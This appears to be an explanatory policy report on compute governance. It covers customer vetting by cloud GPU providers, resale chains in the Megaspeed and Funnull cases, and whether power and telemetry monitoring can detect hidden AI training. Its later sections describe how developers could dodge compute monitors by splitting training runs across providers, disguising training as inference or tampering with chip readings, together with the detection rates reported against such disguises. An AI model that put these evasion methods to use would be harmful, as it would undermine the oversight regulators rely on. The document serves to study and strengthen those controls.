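Some companies had told the department at an earlier stage that skilled criminals would get around identity checks and that honest foreigners would move to providers outside the United States. In its comments on the draft, i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, said that the category of covered services lacked "a coherent and rational scope" and that the rule gave too little guidance on what a "risk-based" programme required. It also argued that the definition of a provider did not take into account which companies have access to customer information. This objection is fair for providers that sell through resellers, since the draft would make them responsible for checks on people they never deal with.

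The department planned to finish the rule in 2024 but did not. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the direct basis for the training reports but left in place the 2021 order that the identity checks rest on. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The department does not appear to have finalised it since. At the end of 2026, US cloud companies probably still have no general duty to verify their foreign customers' identities, although export and sanctions law gives them good reason to.

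### California's attempt

California came closer to binding rules with SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models. Its rules for computing clusters would have applied when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The cluster's operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to repeat the assessment each time the customer returned for that much computing. It would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

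Unlike the Commerce Department's draft, the bill covered both Californian and foreign customers. But it defined a computing cluster as linked machines capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. Under the November 2026 export rule, 759 H100s can be enough to require a licence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, left out the duties on cluster operators.

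A provider that cannot see its customers' workloads would have had the most difficulty assessing a customer's intentions. It could have told from the size of an order that the customer was able to train a covered model, but it would have had only the customer's own statement about whether the customer intended to.

### Posing as a money launderer

The best evidence on how well companies carry out such checks comes from finance. Under international standards, firms that set up companies for clients must identify those clients. Without these checks, criminals can obtain shell companies that own property and hold bank accounts but cannot be traced to a real owner. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers to test whether the firms comply.

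Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for anonymous companies (*Global Shell Games*, 2012). They and their assistants used 21 fictitious identities (Sharman, *Global Shell Games*, guest post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014). They varied the emails at random so that they could compare the replies to each version. Some emails came from ordinary-looking consultants, while others hinted at corruption or terrorist financing, cited the international rules or offered to pay extra for secrecy. The main journal article, *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015), covers 1,793 firms in 177 countries and another 1,722 in the United States.

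Of the firms' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. In a related article, *Does International Law Matter?*, Baradaran, Findley and colleagues reported that roughly one in seven firms was willing to break the rules. Such rates depend heavily on what researchers count as a breach and how they treat the many firms that never reply.

The comparisons between emails are more useful to a regulator. Offers to pay a premium made firms less likely to comply, while citing international law had no significant effect, according to the summary *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014). Fewer firms replied to customers who seemed corrupt, but compliance also fell. This is close to the opposite of a risk-based approach, in which suspicious customers should face more questions.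 *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that firms in the mostly rich countries of the OECD also complied less often than firms in tax havens or developing countries.

Some of this applies directly to cloud accounts. A shell company has genuine incorporation papers, so it can pass the first vetting step while concealing the person the second step is supposed to find. Cloud providers also have the same conflict of interest, because the customers they check are the ones who pay them. A provider with a thousand idle chips and a customer offering to prepay will be tempted to ask few questions.

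Other parts of the experiment transfer less well to compute providers. Setting up a company is a cheap, one-off sale that the firms handled by email. A customer renting hundreds of chips negotiates a contract and pays for months, and the provider can cut it off at any time. Vetting should therefore work better for large orders, but an account opened online with a credit card is much more like the experiment. The researchers also measured how firms responded to inquiries, not whether they went on to set up the companies. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) dates the emails to 2011–12, and many countries have tightened their rules on company ownership since then.

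Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to report their owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

Enforcement seems to matter more than rules on paper. Egan and Heim recount that US banks widely ignored a duty to report large transactions from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce it. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Good compliance is expensive, though. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022.

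### An applicant with nothing wrong on paper

Suppose a drug-discovery start-up in Tallinn asks for 256 B200s on confidential machines for six months. That is below the limit in the November rule. The company has a registered office, two founders with valid passports and money from a small venture fund. It says it will predict how candidate drugs bind to proteins, and that it needs encryption because a partner hospital is supplying patient data. None of the names is on a screening list.

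A careful provider could still phone the hospital on a number it found itself, ask who stands behind the venture fund, and check that the first payment comes from the company's own bank account. These checks might well expose a front. If a Chinese developer were secretly paying for the chips, the money might arrive from an unrelated company in Hong Kong, or the founders might be unable to explain why they need 256 chips instead of 16. But a well-prepared front would have answers and send the money through the fund.

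Suppose instead that the start-up is genuine and passes every check. Four months later its funding runs out, and one founder lets a friend use the machines for a chatbot that impersonates bank staff. The owners, the number of chips and the bills don't change, so nothing prompts the provider to vet the customer again.

A thief might also steal an engineer's password and run the chatbot on the company's machines at night. Vetting would have correctly identified the victim, and may mislead the provider by making the account look trustworthy. The internet addresses that the Commerce Department wanted providers to log would help. A new login from another continent is a good reason to phone the customer, and the provider can see it even if the workload is encrypted, as long as the login goes through the provider's own account page. If the thief connects directly to a program inside the protected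 environment, the provider can see only the network traffic.

Vetting is worth doing even when it fails to predict misuse. When a victim complains about the chatbot, the police can question two real people and trace the payments. Knowing this should deter some founders. It will deter a thief much less, since the records identify someone else.

### Privacy, access and the case for a threshold

Egan and Heim argue that their scheme protects privacy because providers already record chip-hours for billing and would not need to see code or data. That is true of usage records, but their list also includes the home addresses, birth dates and government identification numbers of owners and key staff. A provider that collects these creates a new target for thieves. The Commerce Department's draft partly met this objection by leaving out national identification numbers and telling providers to keep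 the records from employees who didn't need them.

The other main concern is that vetting may shut out legitimate customers. A refugee, a student in a country with poor public records or a dissident who can't safely give a real name may fail an identity check without having done anything wrong. The draft required providers to have a way of helping legitimate customers whose identity they could not verify, but let the providers decide the details. A company worried about penalties may find it easier to refuse such people than to investigate.

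Foreign governments have a different complaint. Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts warned President Macron that the US plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could strengthen American dominance. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could report to their own governments, which would exchange agreed information. Cloud companies would only confirm that a report had been made. France would probably find this more acceptable, but it would be slower and wouldn't help with customers from countries outside the agreement.

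Limiting thorough checks to large purchases addresses much of the concern about privacy and access. At a hypothetical price of $4 per chip-hour, the start-up's 256 chips cost $1,024 an hour, so a basic $39 check costs less than three minutes' rent. Even a $10,000 investigation would be small compared with a bill of about $4.5 million. A student who rents one chip for four hours pays $16, less than half the cost of the basic check. Egan and Heim therefore suggest light checks for everyone and full checks above the threshold.

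This compromise does little to stop criminals from running inference. A fraudster who rents a single machine with a stolen card will pass a light check, and if the workload is encrypted, the provider may learn of the fraud only when the card's owner or a victim complains.

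## Who is responsible when compute is resold?

Vetting protects a provider only if the provider vets the customer who ends up using the compute. A cloud company that sells through one reseller can ask that reseller who the end customers are. If the reseller sells to a second reseller, the cloud company may not know whom to ask.

### One sale through two resellers

Suppose the Dutch model-hosting firm with a parent in Shanghai still wants 800 H100s, but this time goes to a small broker in Cyprus. The broker owns no machines, so it rents the chips from a wholesaler in Ireland, which leases 1,000 H100s from a cloud company in Finland.

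The Dutch firm tells the broker that it will run a customer-service chatbot for Chinese retailers. The broker records the firm's name and Dutch registration number but doesn't think to ask about a parent company. The broker then orders from the wholesaler in its own name and describes the job as "AI inference". The wholesaler told the cloud company months ago that its customers do "general AI work". Nobody has lied, but the cloud company doesn't know that it is supplying a Chinese-owned firm with enough chips to require a licence.

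| | Broker | Wholesaler | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user's identity | Company name, payment details | Unknown | Unknown |
| End user's owner | Unknown, but could ask | Unknown | Unknown |
| Purpose | The firm's own description | "AI inference" | "General AI work" |
| Power to suspend | Can end the firm's contract, and block its login if the broker runs the login system | Can cut off everything the broker rents | Can switch off any machine, but doesn't know which ones the firm uses |

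The closer a company is to the hardware, the stronger its power to suspend service, but the less precisely it can target one customer. Suppose the police tell the cloud company that the Dutch firm is running a fraud. The firm is using 100 of the wholesaler's 125 eight-GPU machines, and only the resellers know which. If neither of them answers the phone on a Saturday night, the cloud company can either wait or switch off all 125 machines, which would also cut off the wholesaler's other customers.

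The resellers also have a commercial reason to withhold the Dutch firm's name, since a cloud company that knew the name could offer the firm a lower price directly.

On online GPU marketplaces such as Vast.ai, owners ranging from data centres to hobbyists list their machines, and customers choose by price and speed. The owner normally sees the job and the marketplace's payment, but not the renter's name. The marketplace has the renter's account details but may have no physical access to the machine. A hobbyist can switch off a machine but can't realistically trace the shareholders of a company that rents it. Since the marketplace deals with both sides, it makes sense for it to check identities. It can also ban a renter from every machine on the site, though the renter may return under another name.

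### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. It became the centre of a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned over personal ties to Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang. (The two are not related.)

According to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company on site and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

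AsiaOne's *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The department will probably refuse any licence application for exports to Megaspeed. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported that the filing cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting chips to unauthorised users or uses, though a finding of risk does not establish that any chip went to China.

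Megaspeed has been accused of diverting chips to China, but the accusation is unproven. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the US senator Tom Cotton (2025) summarised a *New York Times* investigation into the company. It described a route through a subsidiary of Inspur, a sanctioned Chinese company, and near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore whose few employees rarely saw an executive. It also described a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in boxes. Those chips might have been awaiting either shipment to China or installation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The near-empty offices look more suspicious than the boxes for a company reportedly making deals that large, although running a data centre takes few office staff.

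Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore questioned Alice Huang and released her because it found no basis for prosecution, its prime minister said in AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), but the country is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

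Accounts also differ on why the Commerce Department's own inquiry stopped. In *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. EconoTimes attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department. Both could be true. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence.

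The GPU count could do much to rebut the smuggling allegation if the chips are where they should be. It would not show who had used them over the internet, though such remote use was mostly legal before the November rule.

Nvidia's responsibility depends on what it knew. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client, and referred to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Shipping through an intermediary does not protect a seller that knows the final destination. Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay a penalty of about $252 million for shipping equipment through its Korean subsidiary to a listed company in China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). Megaspeed, however, was separate from Nvidia, and nobody has established that Nvidia knew of any diversion.

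Nvidia was also in a weaker position than a cloud company would be. Its "no sell" list could stop future shipments but did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had. A compute provider keeps the machines and can cut off a reseller at any time.

### Funnull

US authorities have made much firmer findings about Funnull Technology, a company in the Philippines that supplied internet infrastructure to fraudsters. On 29 May 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. The findings have not gone through a trial, but two agencies published detailed accounts on the same day.

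The US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* describes how Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them to host fake investment sites. In a typical scam, someone befriends the victim online and persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. Americans reported losing more than $200 million to sites connected with Funnull, an average of over $150,000 per person.

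Besides reselling the addresses, Funnull automatically generated large numbers of domain names and supplied page designs that helped criminals imitate trusted brands. When a legitimate provider tried to take a site down, the criminals could quickly move it to a new name and address. The FBI's *Infrastructure Used to Manage Domains Related to Cryptocurrency Investment Fraud Scams* (2025) confirms that Funnull bought addresses from legitimate US providers and resold them to criminals. The FBI linked 548 Funnull DNS records to more than 332,000 domain names, and saw hundreds of sites move from one address to another on the same day.

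To a cloud company, Funnull could have looked like a single business customer that wanted many addresses, but outsiders could see the pattern. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) had described it in January, four months before the sanctions. In *Infrastructure Laundering*, the security company Silent Push asked why cloud companies were still struggling to keep up with methods that Funnull had used for years and that outside researchers could clearly see.

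Scam websites have to be public to find victims, so researchers could map Funnull's network without access to any cloud company's records. This made Funnull unusually easy to expose, but its business still lasted for years. A reseller's customer who trains a model, or runs one privately to write attack code, may leave no public trace.

The sanctions bar Americans from dealing with Funnull. Because penalties do not depend on knowledge, a cloud company would risk them even if it did not know that its reseller had sold to Funnull.

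### How banks handle other banks' customers

A small bank in Ghana with no branch in New York can send its customers' dollar payments through an account at a large US bank, called its correspondent. The US bank's customer is the Ghanaian bank, and the people making the payments are one step removed. If the Ghanaian bank also handles payments for a smaller bank, that bank's customers are two steps removed.

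The US bank does not normally have to identify any of these people. It must understand the Ghanaian bank's business and ownership, assess its controls against money laundering, and monitor the payments. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, confirmed in 2016 that those standards do not require a correspondent bank to vet its customers' customers.

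The US bank has to look further in some situations. If a payment looks suspicious, it should ask the Ghanaian bank who is behind it. If the Ghanaian bank's customers can use the US account directly, for example by writing cheques on it, the US bank must be satisfied that the Ghanaian bank has checked those customers and can supply their details on request. For certain high-risk foreign banks, US rules also require the US bank to find out which other banks are using the account. It may not serve shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere.

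A reseller that hands out logins to a cloud company's machines is most like the bank whose customers write their own cheques, because its customers operate the machines themselves. By that standard, the Finnish cloud company would need good reason to believe that its resellers had checked their customers and would hand over the details when asked, but it would not need a copy of every end customer's passport. The Irish wholesaler could not have made those checks or handed over those details, because it had never heard of the Dutch firm. A hosting firm that only sells answers from a model is closer to a bank in an ordinary correspondent relationship.

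A cloud company that rents confidential computing machines to a reseller has more reason than a correspondent bank to get the names of the reseller's customers in advance, because it cannot monitor their workloads the way a bank monitors transactions.

The threat of fines can also lead banks to drop customers without judging each one separately. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion, partly because its US bank had failed to monitor huge flows of money from its Mexican affiliate. Many banks decided that low-profit clients in risky countries were not worth the possible fine and closed whole groups of accounts, a practice regulators call de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, a major channel for Somalis abroad sending money home. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of correspondent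 banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments rose. The rules do not explain the whole decline, because low profits were also part of the reason.

Cloud companies could stop supplying some resellers if the law made them responsible for what every reseller's customers do. They would probably drop small resellers in South-East Asia or Africa first, cutting off the universities and start-ups that rely on them. Some of those customers would then turn to sellers who don't check whom they supply.

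### Four ways to divide the duty

Making the last seller solely responsible would cost the least to comply with, because the Cypriot broker already has the Dutch firm's name and could ask about its parent in the same conversation. An honest broker would then discover the owner in Shanghai and stop the sale until somebody had a licence. But a dishonest broker would not ask. Funnull was a last seller whose business was selling to criminals, so a duty to vet its customers would have achieved nothing. A small broker can also close and reopen under a new name faster than a regulator can fine it.

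The Finnish cloud company is much easier to regulate, because it has a building and can't disappear overnight. But if the hardware operator alone were responsible, it would have to answer for a firm two contracts away. Its safest course would be to forbid resale or to make every end customer open an account with it directly. Either would probably have stopped the Dutch firm, but would also have led to the kind of de-risking that banks went through. Making the operator solely responsible makes little sense for a marketplace, where the operator may be the hobbyist with four gaming cards. It also depends on the operator being honest, and in the Megaspeed case the company that bought the chips is the one under suspicion.

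Under joint responsibility, a regulator could collect the full penalty from the broker, the wholesaler or the cloud company and leave them to divide it among themselves. If the broker vanished, the other two would still be liable, so they would choose their buyers more carefully. But all three might ask the Dutch firm for the same documents, or each might assume that another had done so. The regulator would usually pursue the richest company, so the cloud company would have nearly as much reason to drop resellers as if it were solely responsible. The November export rule, which covers "direct or indirect" access, can apply to several companies in one chain, but it does not make them jointly responsible, because each is liable only if it had knowledge.

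The cloud company could also use its contract to require the wholesaler to identify its customers and their owners, keep records, and produce any customer's details within 24 hours. The wholesaler would have to put the same terms into its contract with the broker, and the cloud company would have the right to audit the files. European data protection law already has a similar requirement for a company that processes personal data for a client. The company must pass its obligations down to any subcontractor, and remains fully liable to the client if the subcontractor fails to meet them.

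Under such terms, the broker would have had to ask the Dutch firm about its parent company, and an auditor reading the broker's file would have noticed if the answer was missing. On that Saturday night, the cloud company would have had an emergency number to call and a right to know which 100 machines to switch off. The Dutch firm's documents could have stayed with the broker until somebody needed them, which is better for privacy than sending copies to everyone.

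A contract generally binds only the companies that sign it. If the broker lies, the cloud company can usually act only against the wholesaler, which may have been deceived too. Small resellers can't afford audits. A cloud company may also prefer not to use its right to audit, since an audit could reveal problems it would rather not know about, and US courts have been lenient towards suppliers that ignore dealers two levels down.

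A regulator could deal with that last problem by making the cloud company liable if it fails to pass the terms down or never checks whether anyone follows them. Otherwise, the reseller that broke the terms would be liable. This arrangement handles the Dutch firm's purchase best of those tested here, because it gives the cloud company a reason to check for violations without making it liable for every lie told further down the chain.

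### Buying from several providers

Even perfect records along one resale chain would not show what a customer buys through other chains. Heim and colleagues expected a provider to have little trouble spotting a training run spread across its own data centres. A run spread across several providers would be much harder to spot, because each provider would hold only part of the evidence.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, analyse this kind of evasion. Suppose a rule applies to any training run above one million chip-hours. A run the size of DeepSeek's V3, at 2.788 million, could avoid it in several ways:

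- The developer trains for about 930,000 chip-hours at one provider, moves the half-finished model to a second provider and then finishes at a third.
- It trains at all three providers simultaneously, and the three groups of chips periodically exchange what they have learned.
- It disguises the training as something else, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that it looks like a chatbot service.

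One proposal is for a central body to add up the jobs that a developer splits among providers. Each provider would verify its customers, record the chips, hours and network traffic of every large job, and report them to the body under a code instead of the customer's name. If the same code appeared on three jobs of 930,000 chip-hours each, the body could treat them as one run. The reporting threshold would have to be well below one million chip-hours, or the developer could split its jobs to avoid reporting as easily as it avoids the rule.

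Seferis and Fist aim to make evasion slow rather than impossible. They assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, and count their method as a success if it stretches the work to three years or more. Over three years, a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would need only about 106 chips at a time, which few providers would find unusual, but the developer would get a 2024 model in 2027.

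They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical", given certain assumptions, including that fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training. They say the precise number doesn't matter, but a customer could hide part of a training run with any capable provider that stays outside the scheme.

Network traffic is also becoming a weaker clue. Seferis and Fist cite experiments with small language models that cut communication between sites by a factor of about 500, though these used only four servers of eight H100s each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points to INTELLECT-1, whose developers trained it over the internet, synchronising the sites only once every 38 minutes. A developer could lengthen the interval to make the traffic pattern harder to recognise. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) observes that recent methods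 have made large training runs on scattered hardware more feasible.

The scheme also needs each provider to recognise training on its own machines. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that this defence against splitting "collapses" if customers can disguise training as other work.

Resale also undermines the assumption that a provider knows which customer is running which job. If the Dutch firm trained a model through one reseller in Finland and another in Spain, the central body would receive two reports with different wholesalers' codes and would have no reason to connect them.

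The last seller could identify the end customer by attaching that customer's own code to the order, and every company above it in the resale chain could pass the code along unchanged. Finance already has a suitable code for companies, the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier. Its public record also lists the company's ultimate parent, with some exceptions. The cloud company could report the code without learning the customer's business plans. Front companies would still be a problem, because each would have its own code and could leave the parent entry blank.

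## What can usage patterns reveal?

A provider can use identity checks and resale records to learn who is using its chips. It can try to infer what they are using the chips for by monitoring usage patterns visible from outside the workload, such as the number of chips, the hours of use, the electricity consumed and the network traffic. Providers already collect much of this data to bill customers and keep the machines running.

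### Counting operations from a bill

The simplest use of these records is what Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, which estimates how much computing a customer has used:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a program actually achieves, and 40% is a reasonable guess for training a large model. Suppose a customer rents 750 H100-class chips for 90 days, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second:

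750 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

President Biden's AI order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. This customer would need more than ten years to reach that number with the same chips. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. (Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000, assuming 34% utilisation, but the formula gives about 38,000 on that assumption.)

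The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its own bill, which a customer can hardly falsify, but it has to guess the utilisation. A provider that wants an upper limit can assume 100%, which gives 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations in this example. Even that limit depends on whether the program uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because an H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers and the bill is the same for both.

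The total also covers everything the customer ran, which could be a single training run, a dozen small ones or three months of answering users' questions. The layout of the network can narrow this down, because machines without a fast connection to each other are unlikely to be training one model together.

### Can a power meter improve the estimate?

Electricity use is an imperfect substitute for the guessed utilisation because the amount used per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on A100s, a 25-fold range. Most of the difference came from the length of the numbers. Their values also changed energy use by a factor of almost two, because they affect how many of the chip's transistors switch.

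The team asked how much undeclared work a customer could run without the meter detecting it. Suppose a customer says it is using 42% of an A100's capacity for 16-bit arithmetic, or 131 trillion operations per second, and the auditor has confirmed that this work ran.

- At 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules each, the declared operations draw somewhere between 144 and 287 watts.
- The chip's background power use is uncertain by another 41 watts.
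- A high reading could therefore mean that the declared work is expensive, or that it is cheap and up to 184 watts are going to something else.
- The cheapest extra operations in the experiments cost about 0.51 picojoules, so 184 watts could pay for 361 trillion of them per second.

The chip's whole capacity for 16-bit arithmetic is 312 trillion operations per second. The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. (The ratio can exceed one because the chip handles shorter numbers faster.)

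This worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity simultaneously takes the value that most helps the cheat, which may be impossible in practice. But a schedule that the team constructed to use the same energy as an honest one still hid work worth at least 0.41 of capacity. The figure fell to 0.059 under the tightest conditions they considered, in which the auditor could re-run the declared work at the same chip settings. A blind provider cannot do that, because it doesn't have the customer's program. It can use a power meter to check that rented chips are busy, but not to count operations with any precision.

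### Telling training from inference

The type of work is easier to recognise than the amount. In training, a program makes predictions, works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the errors, and then updates the weights. It repeats this cycle many thousands of times. When several chips train one model together, they must also exchange results in each cycle. Inference involves only the first step, making predictions.

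For their June 2026 paper *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier to detect these differences. It uses nine readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

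The classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings at a time. It also worked well on GPU models that were not in its training data. It has to track how the readings change over time because a single snapshot can make other workloads look like training. In a separate test, about a third of 286 non-training set-ups had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic in the range typical of training.

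In nearly half of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari disguised the training as something else. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. It was less reliable on new disguises, detecting only 43 to 87% of the most difficult ones, which came from an evader who could inspect the internals of an earlier version of the classifier.

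The classifier did much better when the disguised training ran on several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% of it even when the disguise was new. This is encouraging because training a large model takes many GPUs. But no run used more than eight, and the inference examples did not include a service answering many users at once, which is a very common use of rented chips.

Processing a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation in training as in inference. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an evader can therefore never fully hide the energy that training uses. But the provider doesn't know how much text a customer is processing, and a chatbot service that handles three times as much text as a training run would use about as much energy.

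The classifier also needs readings that no one has tampered with. They come from the chip through driver software, which the customer controls on many rented machines. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a tamper-resistant mechanism protects the readings, but no such mechanism is in general use.

### Measuring from outside the chip

A sensor on the power cable avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the supply to a single H200 and recorded the current 10 million times per second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not in its training data. The weight update was the most distinctive part of training, because the chip's electrical signal briefly becomes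 quieter.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. A classifier given examples of three disguises detected the fourth at least 99% of the time in three cases out of four. In the hardest case it detected 48 to 88%, and adding a rule that checks for the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69% in the four models with reported figures.

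These results may not carry over to a working chatbot, because the inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts and not the writing of answers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested both of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from another H200 set-up. The classifier that had examples of disguised training flagged all of the prompt reading as training. The one without such examples flagged only 2.4% of it but completely missed one kind of hidden training. These errors suggest that a provider should test somebody else's classifier on its own machines before relying on it. They do not show that the classifiers are bad, because Kimpson's equipment and test model were different.

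#### Comparing the work with a declaration

Kimpson's own monitor checks whether the current looks like the work the customer has declared. It learns only from recordings of that work, so it needs no examples of training workloads. In tests with a small model of 168 million parameters, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on a busy service. The data are consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as six per hour during active inference.

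The monitor's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. If they leave out a kind of lawful work that the customer does, the monitor may raise false alarms almost constantly, which everyone will notice. If the recordings include some training, the monitor can silently miss hidden training. The recordings also need to span several days. With a short reference from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same inference work on other days.

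This approach would suit a customer whose workload seldom changes, such as the Chinese retailer that wants the export exemption for recommender systems. The provider could supervise a recording of the recommender running, then watch for departures from that pattern. Nobody appears to have tested this on recommenders. An alarm would show only that the workload had changed, perhaps because of a software update. The approach would not work for a research laboratory that runs something new every day.

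#### One meter for a whole building

When thousands of chips train one model, they tend to calculate and exchange data in unison, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The program needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second, but not a sensor on every chip, which would be expensive in a large data centre.

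On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the program caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale experiments, that disguise also required 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result, which would be a serious expense for anyone training a large model.

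These numbers are less certain than those from real chips because they rely on modeled power use for both training and inference. In the simulation, one workload accounted for 90% of the building's peak AI power. A cloud company with hundreds of customers on the same meter would find it harder to detect a single workload. The program detects the rhythm of power use, so other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger it.

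A government watching from a distance would have less evidence of how a site is being used than the compute provider has. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which does not by itself identify it as an AI data centre. The distinctive traffic between chips stays on the internal network. The provider often runs that network and can measure the volume and timing of the traffic even if the customer has encrypted it.

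### Why most flags could be wrong

An accurate classifier can still produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider uses Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to make one decision about each of 10,000 jobs, and 1% of the jobs are prohibited training. The classifier detects 98.9% of training and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work. It would catch 99 of the 100 prohibited jobs but also flag 303 of the other 9,900:

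99 ÷ (99 + 303) ≈ 25%

So only about a quarter of the flags would be right, even assuming that none of the other 9,900 jobs is training. But many customers train models lawfully, and the classifier flags those jobs too. If a fifth of all jobs are lawful training, only about 4% of the flags point to a prohibited job.

| Kind of job | Jobs with no lawful training | Flags | Jobs with lawful training | Flags |
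|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited training | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Lawful training | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,978 |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 303 | 7,900 | 242 |
| Flags that are right | | 25% | | 4% |

The provider could demand stronger evidence before it flags a job. If all training were prohibited, it would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 3.06% to about 0.1%, without missing any more training, for nine out of ten flags to be right. Even a better classifier would not separate lawful training from prohibited training, because it would flag both equally well. The two usually differ in who the customer is, how much computing it used or whether it has a licence.

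It therefore makes sense to begin with customer size. A provider might have only 30 customers large enough to train a model that a rule covers, and it will have negotiated a contract with most of them. If the classifier flags 12, an employee can phone them all in a day and ask what they are doing. Heim and colleagues propose a similar process in which large customers would declare what they intend to run, the provider would compare the declaration with the classifier's result, and a person would investigate where the classifier was unsure. They warn that even a 5% error rate could be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

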